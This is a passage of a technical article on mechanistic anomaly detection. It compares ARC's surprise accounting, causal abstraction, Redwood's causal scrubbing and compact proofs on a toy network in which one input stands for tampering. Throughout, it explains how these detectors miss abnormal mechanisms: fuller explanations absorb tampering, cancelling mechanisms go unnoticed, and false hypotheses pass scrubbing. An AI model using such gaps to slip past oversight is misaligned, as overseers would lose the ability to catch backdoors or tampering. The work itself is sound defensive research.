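| Final OR and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR, NOT pattern and AND/OR pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The total stops at 23 because of how Hilton built the circuit. He chose the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR. This fixed 23 features that each had two possible values: the final gate, 15 matches between wires and 7 between gates. The explanation includes all of them, and the rest of the circuit is random. ARC's general rule is to compare the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, although a chance pattern in the random half could still provide one.

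In this case, the best explanation amounts to a proof, but this isn't true of every circuit. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs are designed to look random, Hilton would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the outputs as random.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing among statistical models, has a similar form. For a model with k adjustable parameters and n observations, the score is k ln n − 2 ln L, where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Dividing by 2 ln 2 converts this to bits, giving (k/2) log₂ n for the parameters plus log₂(1/L) for the data. But BIC adds more bits per parameter as the number of observations grows, whereas noticing a gate adds 1 bit regardless of the number of outputs counted.

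Surprise accounting also differs from model selection in its purpose, which is to explain why the existing circuit behaves as it does. Given the 256 outputs as data, a model-selection method would replace the circuit with one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE.

### What a gate costs

A reader of the post asked why noticing the final OR counts as only 1 bit, since one also has to say which gate is an OR. The circuit has 15 AND and OR gates, so specifying one would take another 3.9 bits. Hilton conceded that the bit count was somewhat arbitrary. It depends on a reference class, the population of circuits from which one imagines drawing this one. In his reference class, each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. He called this arbitrariness an obstacle to formalising both heuristic explanations and surprise accounting.

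Other reference classes give different totals for the same circuit. If three-quarters of the gates in the population are ORs, noticing the final OR adds only 0.4 bits. But a pair of one AND and one OR is then less common and adds 1.4 bits, so the total for the full explanation is 25.3 bits instead of 23. If the population consists of circuits built the way Hilton built his, the two halves always negate each other, so there is no surprise to explain and the total is 0.

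Choosing an explanation is harder for trained networks because training has shaped the weights, and someone may have planted a backdoor during training. ARC therefore expected to need to develop the explanation in parallel with training. It planned to start with a generic explanation that has many adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent, the method used to train the network, to minimize the total surprise.

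Hilton wanted to allow explanations that use different reference classes, combine several, or rely on "subjective" ones that don't correspond to a precise probability distribution. He said ARC was preparing a paper on these issues, but that the central one was still unresolved.

The paper may have been *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, October 2024), although ARC dates most of the work to 2023. One requirement it considers is that an estimator's errors should average zero over a specified distribution of similar problems. This distribution is much like a reference class.

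They tried the requirement on the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate a permanent, one multiplies together one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and adds up the products for every such choice. The row totals, the column totals and the total of the table each give a rough estimate. Linear regression can combine the three estimates so that the errors average zero over random tables. But the combined estimate is negative for some tables with no negative entries, whose permanents can't be negative. Multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the whole-table estimate avoids this, but as far as they know, its errors don't average zero over any natural distribution.

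The paper concludes that judging estimators by their errors over a distribution is unlikely to work. It instead proposes a condition modelled on the law of iterated expectations, but an estimator might meet that condition by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. The paper therefore does not supply a reference class that everyone should use.

ARC has since concentrated on outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains, but the problem of scoring explanations remains. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of personal notes on ARC's plans, conjectures that a suitable "explanation quality measuring machine" exists for a family of logic problems.

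The Alignment Research Center research update suggests describing structure through compression. One relevant measure is an object's sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the object, where the set is small enough that only random-looking detail remains unspecified. Hilton's circuit, for instance, is a typical member of the set of circuits whose bottom half negates the top half. The accounting would then include the bits needed to describe the reference class instead of assuming the class.

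Sophistication is uncomputable unless the programs have a time limit. The staff member's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without training data. A short program and a random seed can reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the training. A useful description might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. The staff member calls many of these ideas half-baked.

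### Three ways to measure an explanation's surprise

The surprise of an explanation could mean at least three things:

- Description length is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down.
- Information gain is the amount the explanation reveals about the network's internal values or parts. If something has probability q by default and p given the explanation, the gain is log₂(p/q).
- Computational cost is the work needed to produce an estimate from the explanation.

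In Hilton's circuit, description length and information gain are equal. Writing down that two paired gates differ takes 1 bit. By default, each of the four combinations of AND and OR has probability 1/4. Once we know that the gates differ, the two remaining combinations have probability 1/2 each, so the information gain is log₂(0.5/0.25), which is also 1 bit.

They differ on the two-gate circuit from the previous section, where s = z₁ + z₂. If we measure description length by the number of covariances the explanation tracks, adding the covariance of s and z₂ increases it by one, however strong the relation is. The average information gain depends on that strength. For two jointly normal values with correlation r, it is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. For s and z₂, r² is 1/2, so the gain is 0.5 bits. With a correlation of 0.99, it would be 2.8 bits.

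Both measures have a loophole, because they don't count information built into the estimator. Someone could build an estimator with a single switch that makes it run Hilton's circuit on all 256 inputs and report the results. Turning the switch on takes 1 bit and leaves no surprise, so the total is 1 bit instead of 23, but this doesn't explain why the circuit always outputs TRUE.

Counting computing steps exposes this trick, since the estimator has to run the circuit 256 times. But adding steps to bits requires deciding how many steps equal one bit, and the total then loses an advantage that ARC claimed for surprise accounting, that both of its parts have the same unit. A compromise is to choose among explanations by counting bits with the estimator fixed, and to count computing steps only when comparing estimators.

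### How many samples to count

The surprise of the behaviour depends on how many outputs one counts. Hilton could count all 256 outputs, but most networks have far too many possible inputs for this, and networks with continuous inputs have infinitely many. For these networks, one would have to use a sample, and the formula does not determine its size.

An explanation found from a sample can cover more than the sample. In the discussion of the post, ARC suggested starting from a claim that sampling supports, such as that a model does something bad less than once in a million runs. One would then look for the best explanation of that claim and use it to check how likely the bad outcome is. In Hilton's circuit, the 23-bit explanation is probably also the best one for the weaker claim that the output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and it shows that the output is TRUE on all of them.

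The best explanation can still depend on the sample size. If we know only that the final gate is an OR, each output of Hilton's circuit adds 0.415 bits. For up to 53 outputs, this explanation totals less than 23 bits and is better than the full explanation.

The same thing happens in the example network, where the output is 1 if at least one of a and b is 1. Suppose an explanation uses only a. When a is 1, it predicts an output of 1 with certainty and is always right. When a is 0, it assigns probability 0.001 to an output of 1, because that is how often b is 1. These cases average 0.0114 bits of surprise each and make up a tenth of trusted data, so about 0.00114 bits of surprise remain per sample. Adding b to the explanation removes all of it. If adding b makes the explanation 10 bits longer, it lowers the total bit count only when there are more than about 8,800 samples.

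| Trusted samples | Surprise remaining with a alone | Cost of adding b | Best explanation | Surprise of Q's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 bits | 10 bits | a alone | 10.0 bits |
| 8,000 | 9.1 bits | 10 bits | a alone | 10.0 bits |
| 10,000 | 11.4 bits | 10 bits | a and b | 0 bits |
| 100,000 | 114 bits | 10 bits | a and b | 0 bits |

On Q, where only b is 1, the explanation that uses a alone gives the output a probability of 0.001, so the output stands out. Once the explanation includes b, it predicts this output. More trusted data makes this method worse at catching Q, because rare tampering eventually appears enough times in the sample to be worth explaining.

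The figures in the table are averages. A particular sample may give a different answer, and a single trusted input can determine whether Q looks surprising. Most samples of 1,000 trusted inputs contain no case in which b alone produces the output, but if one does appear, it contributes almost 10 bits. The other inputs where a is 0 add small amounts, bringing the total to about 10.1 bits, which is already enough to make adding b worthwhile.

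The result also depends on how many bits it takes to specify b, and so on the reference class. If b takes 1 bit, adding it would reduce the total number of bits after about 880 samples. If it takes 20 bits, that would happen after about 17,500. Someone therefore has to choose a bit count for b and a sample size, just as someone has to choose ε for the epsilon criterion.

### From a ranking to a verdict

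Even when one explanation clearly has the lowest total, that total measures only how well the explanation accounts for the trusted data. To decide whether the explanation applies to a new input, one has to calculate how surprising the new output is given the explanation, and choose a threshold. With a alone and a threshold of 5 bits, Q is abnormal and P, R and S are normal. With both a and b, all four are normal at any threshold above zero.

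Surprise accounting avoids one problem that the epsilon criterion had with R, where both bits are 1. The explanations "a, or failing that b" and "b, or failing that a" predict the same outputs, so R's output is equally surprising under both. If they also take the same number of bits to describe, their totals are equal, and the verdict on R no longer depends on which one we choose. But surprise accounting also doesn't determine whether a or b is the reason for the output.

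Choosing the explanation with the lowest total can also hide a change of mechanism. For example, a network might output 1 when the sum of several contributions is positive, and 0 otherwise. On half of the trusted data, three mechanisms are active. The first adds 1, the second subtracts 1 and the third adds 1. On the other half, none of them is active and the output is 0. The first mechanism alone predicts every output correctly, so an explanation that mentions only the first has a lower total than one that mentions all three.

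Suppose that, on a new input, the third mechanism fails and a fourth, which was never active on trusted data, adds 1 in its place. The output is still 1. The explanation with the lowest total leaves out the second and third mechanisms, because they cancel each other on trusted data and omitting them saves bits. It therefore still predicts the output with no surprise, and the input passes. An explanation that included all three original mechanisms would predict a sum of 0 and reveal the substitution.

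## Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing: which activations can be swapped

An explanation can predict every output of a network and still omit mechanisms whose effects cancel out. Researchers can look for such omissions by taking an internal value from a run on one input, inserting it into a run on another, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing are two formal versions of this test.

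### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that calculates it from the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, neurons and outputs. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, for instance by holding a neuron at 0.7 whatever the input.

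Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm for the task has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares the two. Given two pentagons, a triangle and a square, it answers False. An intervention that sets the first variable to False changes the answer to True, although the shapes are the same.

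Testing whether a network implements this algorithm requires an alignment between the two, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm and translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. An alignment can leave neurons out. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the task, four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for the first pair, another four stand for the second pair, and the next layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

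Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level model (the algorithm). The alignment provides a function τ, which translates a complete state of L into a state of H, and a function ω, which translates interventions. H is a constructive abstraction of L if every intervention i that ω can translate satisfies

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

where "Solve" gives the values that all the variables take after the intervention. In other words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm.

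### Interchange interventions

Researchers rarely know how to translate hidden activations into the variables of a simpler algorithm. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by replacing an internal value, in both the network and the algorithm, with the value it takes on another input.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S₁ and then adds the third, and that a hidden neuron, L₃, holds S₁. On the input (1, 3, 5), the algorithm has S₁ = 4 and outputs 9. On (4, 5, 6), it has S₁ = 9 and outputs 15. Putting the S₁ of 9 into the run on (1, 3, 5) gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then copies the activation of L₃ from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 3, 5). If the network also outputs 14, this is evidence that L₃ holds S₁.

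The inputs determine how L₃ encodes S₁, so we don't have to specify the encoding separately. For example, the activation of L₃ on (4, 5, 6) stands for S₁ = 9. If L₃ has the same activation on two inputs with different values of S₁, no such encoding exists, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It can be below 100% even for a network that makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three neurons hold max(x₁ − x₂, 0), max(x₂ − x₁, 0) and x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the neurons hold 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3.

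They simplify this network to an algorithm that records in one bit which number is larger, then outputs that number. The two always give the same output on ordinary inputs, but their outputs can differ when activations are swapped. The two difference neurons hold 5 and 0 when the inputs are 9 and 4. Copying these values into the run on 3 and 1 makes the network output (5 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The algorithm's bit is the same for both pairs, so it still outputs 3 after the swap. The network uses the size of the difference, not just which number is larger, so the one-bit algorithm does not satisfy the definition above.

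### Degrees of faithfulness

The definition is all or nothing, and few explanations of real networks would meet it. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define approximate abstraction, which requires choosing a measure of how similar two states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. Interchange intervention accuracy scores each swap 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, then takes the average. A more cautious user could take the worst case instead. They say the choice depends on the application, and suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation on some inputs but not on others.

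The example network outputs 1 if a or b is 1. A simpler model of it is "the output is a". Swapping a between two trusted inputs produces a mismatch only if the receiving input has b = 1 and the other has a = 0. This has probability 0.001 × 0.1, so the simpler model's accuracy is 99.99%. The model "the output is a or b" has an accuracy of 100% and agrees with the network on every input. The simpler model omits b, so it disagrees with the network on Q even without a swap, since a is 0 and the output is 1.

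### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by an AI safety organisation, takes a different approach to the same kind of hypothesis. It intervenes only on the network, and makes only those swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is correct. A hypothesis has three parts:

- G is a graph of the network's computation. Researchers may rewrite the network in a more convenient form, as long as G gives the same result on every input in the dataset.
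- I is an interpretation graph, whose nodes compute features that people can understand.
- c is a correspondence that matches each node of I to a different node of G. Wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have an arrow between their counterparts.

G usually includes the correct label and the performance measure, so the behaviour to explain is "the network does well on this dataset".

In Redwood's example, the input consists of three numbers (z₁, z₂ and z₃) and a label. The network has nodes A, B and C, which all feed into D. The hypothesis is that A represents whether z₁ is greater than 3, B represents whether z₂ is greater than 3, D represents whether at least one of z₁ and z₂ is greater than 3, and C is irrelevant. This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap.

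A swap between equivalent values replaces an activation with one from an input on which the matching feature has the same value. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have z₁ greater than 3, so A's activations on them should be interchangeable. D's should be too, because each input has at least one of its first two numbers above 3.

Replacements for irrelevant values can come from any input in the dataset. This applies to C's activation and to the parts of A's input that carry z₂ and z₃, since only z₁ is supposed to matter to A.

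Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run:

1. Choose a random reference input from the dataset and start at the output node.
2. For each parent of the node that the hypothesis treats as relevant, choose a random input on which the matching feature has the same value as on the reference input. Calculate the parent's activation by repeating steps 2 to 4 with the new input as the reference.
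3. Choose one more random input and use it for all the irrelevant parents of the node.
4. Calculate the node from these activations.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with that of the original network.

If a node affects the output by several routes, each route gets its own copy of the node, which may be computed from a different input, so the procedure turns the graph into a tree. Redwood reports the result as the share of performance recovered, where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance when the labels are shuffled.

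Many researchers test whether a component matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research argues that this tests a different claim, because the network may rely on the component's usual range of values even if it doesn't matter which value goes with which input. Resampling keeps the usual range and removes only the link to the current input.

### What the resampling preserves

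Redwood describes the result as a maximum-entropy distribution, where entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. The theorem states that scrubbing gives the inputs at the ends of the tree's branches the most unpredictable joint distribution among those in which each node of the interpretation graph receives every combination of incoming values as often as in an ordinary run. If the number of possible inputs is finite, only one distribution has this property.

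The frequencies stay the same because each replacement is a random member of the same class as the input it replaces. Suppose 70% of the dataset has z₁ greater than 3. A random reference input falls into this class 70% of the time, and its replacement is drawn at random from the same class, so the replacement has the same distribution as a random input from the dataset. The entropy is as high as possible because separate branches share no information except the value of the feature where they meet.

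In Redwood's example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are always equal in the dataset. Scrubbing ensures that either both values are above 3 or neither is, because D depends on this combination. But the two values no longer have to be equal, so A may receive a 5 while B receives an 8. If the network relies on the equality, its performance will usually fall.

### Where the swap-based methods disagree

A third method, locally consistent abstraction, checks one step at a time. It looks for a translation from each node's activations to the matching feature that leaves outputs unchanged. It then checks that calculating the next node and translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then calculating the next feature. Unlike the other two methods, it does not follow the effect of a change all the way to the output.

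Three small networks show how the methods differ.

| Network | Hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is "a or b" | The output is "neither a nor b" | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |
| Two nodes each copy a, and the output is their average | The output comes from one of the nodes alone | Reject | Rejects | Accepts |
| A hidden node copies c, and the output is always 1 | The hidden node holds a | Accept | Accepts | Rejects |

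Causal scrubbing accepts "neither a nor b" because it uses the interpretation only to sort inputs into groups. "a or b" and "neither a nor b" divide the inputs into the same two groups, so they permit the same swaps. The other methods compare the network's output with the hypothesis's output, and here the two outputs are always opposite.

In the network with two copies of a, changing one copy moves the output only halfway, so the hypothesis fails under interchange interventions. It also fails under scrubbing, because the omitted copy takes its value from a random input. It passes a local check that takes all its values from one input at a time, because both copies equal the output on every input.

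When the output is always 1, no swap can change it, so a hypothesis can include any invented mechanism and still pass a test that compares only outputs, such as interchange intervention accuracy. The invented mechanism fails local consistency, and would fail the full definition of causal abstraction, because a value of c does not determine the value of a. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore a weaker test than the definition it approximates.

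The methods also treat small errors differently. For example, a network might simulate a double pendulum, whose motion magnifies tiny differences, while a hypothesis describes the same simulation with slightly coarser rounding. The error at each step is tiny, so a local check scores the hypothesis well. Over a long simulation, the errors grow until the hypothesis's final positions are unrelated to the network's, so the other two methods score it badly.

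The strictest test may not be the best one for anomaly detection. If a test accepts only complete explanations, an explanation may have to include the abnormal mechanism to pass, and it would then account for the outputs that should be flagged.

### Features that coincide and false hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always agree on the dataset, because they permit the same swaps. Redwood Research notes that even when two features are only strongly correlated, mistaking a detector of one for a detector of the other will barely affect the test result. In the vault example, if the trusted data contains no tampering, scrubbing cannot distinguish "the diamond is there" from "the camera shows a diamond."

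The example network has this problem in small samples. About 37% of samples of 1,000 trusted inputs contain no case of b = 1. On such a sample, "the output is a" and "the output is a or b" both recover 100% of performance, although they describe Q differently.

Scrubbing can also raise performance, which allows a false hypothesis to pass. In one case Redwood describes, a network uses a rule of thumb and has a separate circuit that suppresses it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the circuit only lowers performance. A hypothesis that omits the circuit can therefore make the rule seem to account for all of the performance, so that nobody looks for the other components that contribute.

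Scrubbing can also make a network appear more accurate than it is by reducing noise. Suppose two unwanted terms are always equal and each has variance 1, so their sum has variance 4. If scrubbing draws them from different inputs, the variance of the sum falls to 2.

The increase can be large, as in a game where a model is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number. On easy rounds, a correct answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1. On hard rounds, a correct answer scores 10, a wrong one −20, and "I don't know" scores 0. The model cannot unscramble numbers, so it guesses on easy rounds and answers "I don't know" on hard ones. If half the rounds are easy, it averages 0.25 points.

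To test the false hypothesis that the model computes the correct answer on hard rounds, scrubbing replaces each hard round with a random round that has the same answer under that hypothesis. Half the time, the replacement is an easy round on which the model happened to guess the bit that is correct for the hard round, and it scores 10. Hard rounds now average 5 points instead of 0. Easy rounds fall from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of their replacements are hard rounds with the answer "I don't know". The overall average rises from 0.25 to 2.625. Such a large increase would look suspicious by itself, but in a larger hypothesis, a gain like this could hide losses elsewhere.

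### The choice of graph

The result also depends on how researchers rewrite the network. They may split a node into several terms, merge nodes or duplicate them, as long as the output stays the same on the dataset. In the example network, the output always agrees with the label "a or b", so they could rewrite the network and its score together as the constant 1. The hypothesis that no input matters would then recover 100% of performance without explaining anything.

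Less extreme rewrites can also change the verdict on an input, as the two restatements of the example network show. The first uses a and a term for "b without a", and the second uses b and a term for "a without b". In the first, the hypothesis that only a matters recovers 99.94% of performance, and R, where both bits are 1, keeps its output and so looks normal. In the second, the similar hypothesis that only "a without b" matters recovers 99.39%, but that term is 0 on R, so scrubbing usually changes the output to 0 and makes R look abnormal.

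The result of scrubbing also depends on whether irrelevant values are drawn from the same random input or from different ones. In the network from the previous section, the output is 1 when a sum of contributions is positive. On half of the trusted data, three mechanisms contribute 1, −1 and 1, and on the other half none of them is active. To test the hypothesis that only the first mechanism matters, scrubbing replaces the values of the other two with values from random inputs. If both values come from the same input, they always cancel, and scrubbing recovers 100% of performance. If they come from different inputs, one mechanism is active without the other half the time. Half of those cases give the wrong output, so the network is right 75% of the time. Shuffled labels would give 50%, so the hypothesis recovers half of the performance.

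Redwood uses one random input for all the irrelevant parents of a node, because otherwise the result would depend on details such as whether the graph shows a layer as one node or as many. But with this rule, the hypothesis that leaves out the two cancelling mechanisms passes scrubbing. Scrubbing also does not detect the substitution described in the previous section, where the third mechanism fails and a new one replaces it.

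### Explanations that later arguments can overturn

Redwood replies to these counterexamples that explanations of networks are open to revision, just as ARC's heuristic arguments are. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the method as a way to evaluate particular considerations, not as a fully valid way to explain a network automatically.

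They also propose a repair, which Redwood Research expected to work fairly well. An adversary tries to change the score as much as possible by adding detail to the hypothesis, including anything important that the original left out. In the guessing game, the adversary would add whether a round is easy or hard. Scrubbing could then replace hard rounds only with other hard rounds, and the average would return to 0.25.

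One can combine two hypotheses by permitting only the swaps that both permit. This works when the hypotheses use compatible graphs. In practice, however, hypotheses often rewrite the network, and there is no agreed way to combine them when their rewrites are incompatible.

The repair makes explanations more complete, which can hinder anomaly detection. If someone proposes that only a matters in the example network, an adversary can raise the score by adding b. The hypothesis then covers tampering as well as the normal mechanism.

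One of the method's creators later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret its scores. He suggested using the scores to search for explanations, but judging those explanations by what people can do with them, such as distinguishing between mechanisms that a model uses. Anomaly detection is one such test.

### Scrubbing a new input

We can turn scrubbing into an anomaly criterion by using the new input as the reference input and drawing all the replacements from trusted data. If the output usually stays the same, the mechanisms in the hypothesis are enough to produce it, and the input counts as normal. If not, the output depended on something that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The criterion needs a threshold for "usually", but in the example network any threshold between 1% and 90% gives the same verdicts for the two hypotheses that explain the behaviour well.

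Performance here means agreement with the label "a or b". The original network's agreement is 100%. With shuffled labels, agreement falls only to 82.02%, because the output is usually 1. Under the hypothesis that only a matters, scrubbing replaces b with its value on a random trusted input. The output is then wrong only when a is 0 and the old and new values of b differ, which has probability 0.1 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.0002. Agreement is therefore 99.98%, and the share of performance recovered is 99.89%.

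| Relevant bits | Performance recovered | P survives | Q survives | R survives | S survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.01% | 90.01% | 90.01% | 90.01% |
| b | 0.01% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| a | 99.89% | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| a and b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the hypothesis is that only a matters, the criterion flags Q and passes P, R and S, as it should. It passes all four if the hypothesis is that a and b both matter. The second hypothesis is the better explanation, but the criterion misses Q when using it, so the method needs a separate rule for choosing the hypothesis.

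One could take the smallest hypothesis that recovers a given share of performance. This rule selects the bit a alone and flags Q at 99.8%, but selects both bits and passes Q at 99.9%. The required share has the same role as ε in the epsilon criterion, and the scrubbing procedure does not determine it.

Q passes under the complete hypothesis because that hypothesis treats the two ways of producing the output as equivalent. Scrubbing begins at the output, where the matching feature is "a or b", so it can replace Q with any trusted input on which this feature is 1. On 99.99% of those inputs, a is 1. Almost every scrubbed run on Q therefore uses the normal mechanism, so the result has little to do with Q itself.

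A more detailed interpretation could require the replacement to match Q on both a and b. But most samples of 1,000 trusted inputs contain no match for Q, so scrubbing has nothing to swap in. Redwood lists this as a general limitation, since the method can only use combinations that occur in the data. Treating a missing match as a sign of an anomaly would usually catch Q, but it would also flag R in about 41% of samples, because inputs where both bits are 1 are also rare. The criterion would then detect unusual combinations of features instead of unusual mechanisms.

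If a feature is continuous, an input will almost certainly have no match, because Redwood's version requires the feature to have exactly the same value on both inputs. Redwood has experimented with allowing approximate matches, but this requires deciding how close a match should be.

### Scrubbing as a heuristic estimator

ARC's work on heuristic arguments influenced causal scrubbing, which can be described as a heuristic estimator of the network's average performance. By default, the estimator treats the label and all the routes from the input to the output as independent, so it draws a separate random input for each route. In the example network, this gives the shuffled-label figure of 82.02%. One then supplies an argument that certain routes have to use the reference input or share a random one. Keeping the route from a raises the estimate to 99.98%, and also keeping the route from b raises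 it to 100%.

Unlike covariance propagation, a scrubbing argument applies unchanged to single inputs. One scrubs the new input many times and averages the results, as in the table above.

Scrubbing tests by sampling whether the output depends on *a*, and does not derive this dependence from the weights, so it is not the deductive estimator that ARC wants. It can also take a lot of computation, because it visits a node once for every route from that node to the output. In a graph with ten layers of two nodes, where every node feeds both nodes of the next layer, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes through the layers.

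The description also lets us choose a hypothesis by surprise accounting. If we use information gain, one of the measures in the previous section, an argument adds bits to the total according to how much it narrows the choice of replacement inputs. Requiring a route to use the reference input narrows the choice from N trusted inputs to one, which adds log₂ N bits. With a alone, about 0.00114 bits of surprise remain per sample. Adding b reduces this surprise but adds log₂ N bits, so it lowers the total only when N is more than about 11,900, where log₂ N is about 13.5.

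But scrubbing requires only the same value of b on the route from b, not the same input. Since b is nearly always 0, this requirement excludes hardly any inputs and takes 0.0114 bits on average. If these bits are counted once, including b lowers the total after 10 samples. If they are counted for every sample, including b never lowers the total, because they are ten times the saving. With 10,000 trusted inputs, counting bits for the whole input leaves b out and flags Q, while counting bits once for the value of b includes it and lets Q pass.

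## Proofs as explanations

A checked proof remains correct whatever is discovered later, unlike a heuristic estimate or a causal scrubbing result, which a later argument can overturn. However, a proof need not explain anything, since one can prove how often a network is right by running it on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) looks for proofs much shorter than this exhaustive check, because a short proof has to use some fact about how the network works.

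### Length and tightness

Hilton's circuit, which always outputs TRUE because one half negates the other, shows how structure shortens a proof. The exhaustive proof runs the circuit on all 256 inputs. A structural proof needs only 23 checks, one for each feature in the full explanation. For a circuit of the same design with 16 inputs, the exhaustive proof would need 65,536 runs and the structural one 47 checks.

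Gross and colleagues prove that a neural network's average score on a given distribution of inputs is at least b. Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program's result never exceeds the true average. The argument is short compared with the network, so they measure a proof's length by the number of computing steps the program takes. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the true average.

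The two extremes are the exhaustive proof, which is the longest and gives a perfectly tight bound, and the trivial proof that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work and is true of every network. Neither requires any understanding of the network, but a proof that is both short and tight does. Length and tightness together therefore measure how much of the network's structure someone has understood.

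*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to grade explanations of a network found by any other method. The program then takes the explanation as input along with the weights. A mistaken explanation can make the bound loose but not false.

Causal scrubbing gives the unexplained parts of a network values from random inputs, whereas a proof has to assume the values that reduce accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. In the example network, the output is 1 if a or b is 1. If an explanation mentions only a, scrubbing b leaves the output correct 99.98% of the time. Under pessimal ablation, b takes the wrong value whenever a is 0, so the proof guarantees a correct output only 90% of the time.

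More understanding of a network can tighten a bound. Suppose a network answers correctly whenever two contributions add up to more than −1. The first is 10y and the second is −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Adding the worst case of each gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, which is too low to prove that the network answers correctly. The bound is loose because it sets y to 0 in the first contribution and to 1 in the second. Someone who knows that the second depends mainly on y can move −10y into the first, where it cancels. The worst case is then −0.1, and the proof succeeds. Gross and colleagues use a general version of this step.

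### An anomaly criterion from a proof

The test in the Alignment Research Center post is whether the normal reason still applies to a new input. This test can be exact if the explanation is a proof by cases, where each case shows that a premise about the network's internal values implies the output. A new input counts as normal if it satisfies the premise of at least one case, and as abnormal otherwise. This criterion is an illustration, and Gross and colleagues do not propose it.

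| Cases in the proof | Proven rate of output 1 on trusted data | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (trivial proof) | 0 | P, Q, R, S |
| If b = 1, the output is 1 | 0.001 | P, S |
| If a = 1, the output is 1 | 0.9 | Q |
| Both of these cases | 0.9001 | None |
| All eight inputs separately | 0.9001 | None |

The case for *a* alone proves nearly all of the behaviour and gives the intended verdicts. Adding the case for *b* raises the bound to its exact value, but Q then satisfies a premise and passes. As with the epsilon criterion, explaining the trusted data better makes detection worse, and someone has to decide how tight a bound to require, since Q is caught at 0.9 but missed at anything higher.

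Like surprise accounting, a preference for short proofs rules out exceptions for single inputs. "If a = 1, except on input S" is a valid premise, but it is longer than "if a = 1" and proves a lower rate, about 0.8991. The same preference favours passing R, where both bits are 1, because "if a = 1" is shorter than "if a = 1 and b = 0" and proves more. Whether R passes therefore depends on which internal values a premise can use. If only b and "a without b" are available, no single case covers both P and R.

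A premise can also come too late in the calculation. "If the output is 1, the output is 1" is short, valid and covers every input of interest. Measuring how often the premise holds still takes work, but the premise does not distinguish one mechanism from another. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) similarly warns that a premise at a layer too close to the output may cover every way of producing that output.

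### Rules that researchers have proved and used

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* introduced layer properties, the published concept closest to this criterion. A layer property is a pattern of internal values that provably implies a given output on every input that produces the pattern. In the paper's small example, two neurons feed two outputs. The first output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the second output is the reverse. If the first neuron is on (above 0) and the second is off, the first output must be larger.

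*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that finds such patterns automatically. The tool records a layer's values on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the output from those values. Each path that leads to a single answer becomes a candidate rule. The tool then passes the rule with the most supporting examples to Marabou, a program for proving properties of neural networks. Marabou searches for a counterexample within the range of values spanned by those examples. If it finds one or runs out of time, the tool narrows the range, if necessary down to a single example, where the rule is certain to hold.

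They tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covers 4,332 training images. But the rule concerns the last layer, which has ten neurons, one for each digit, so it comes close to restating the output. A rule for the digit 2 concerns the previous layer, which has 32 neurons. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the rest.

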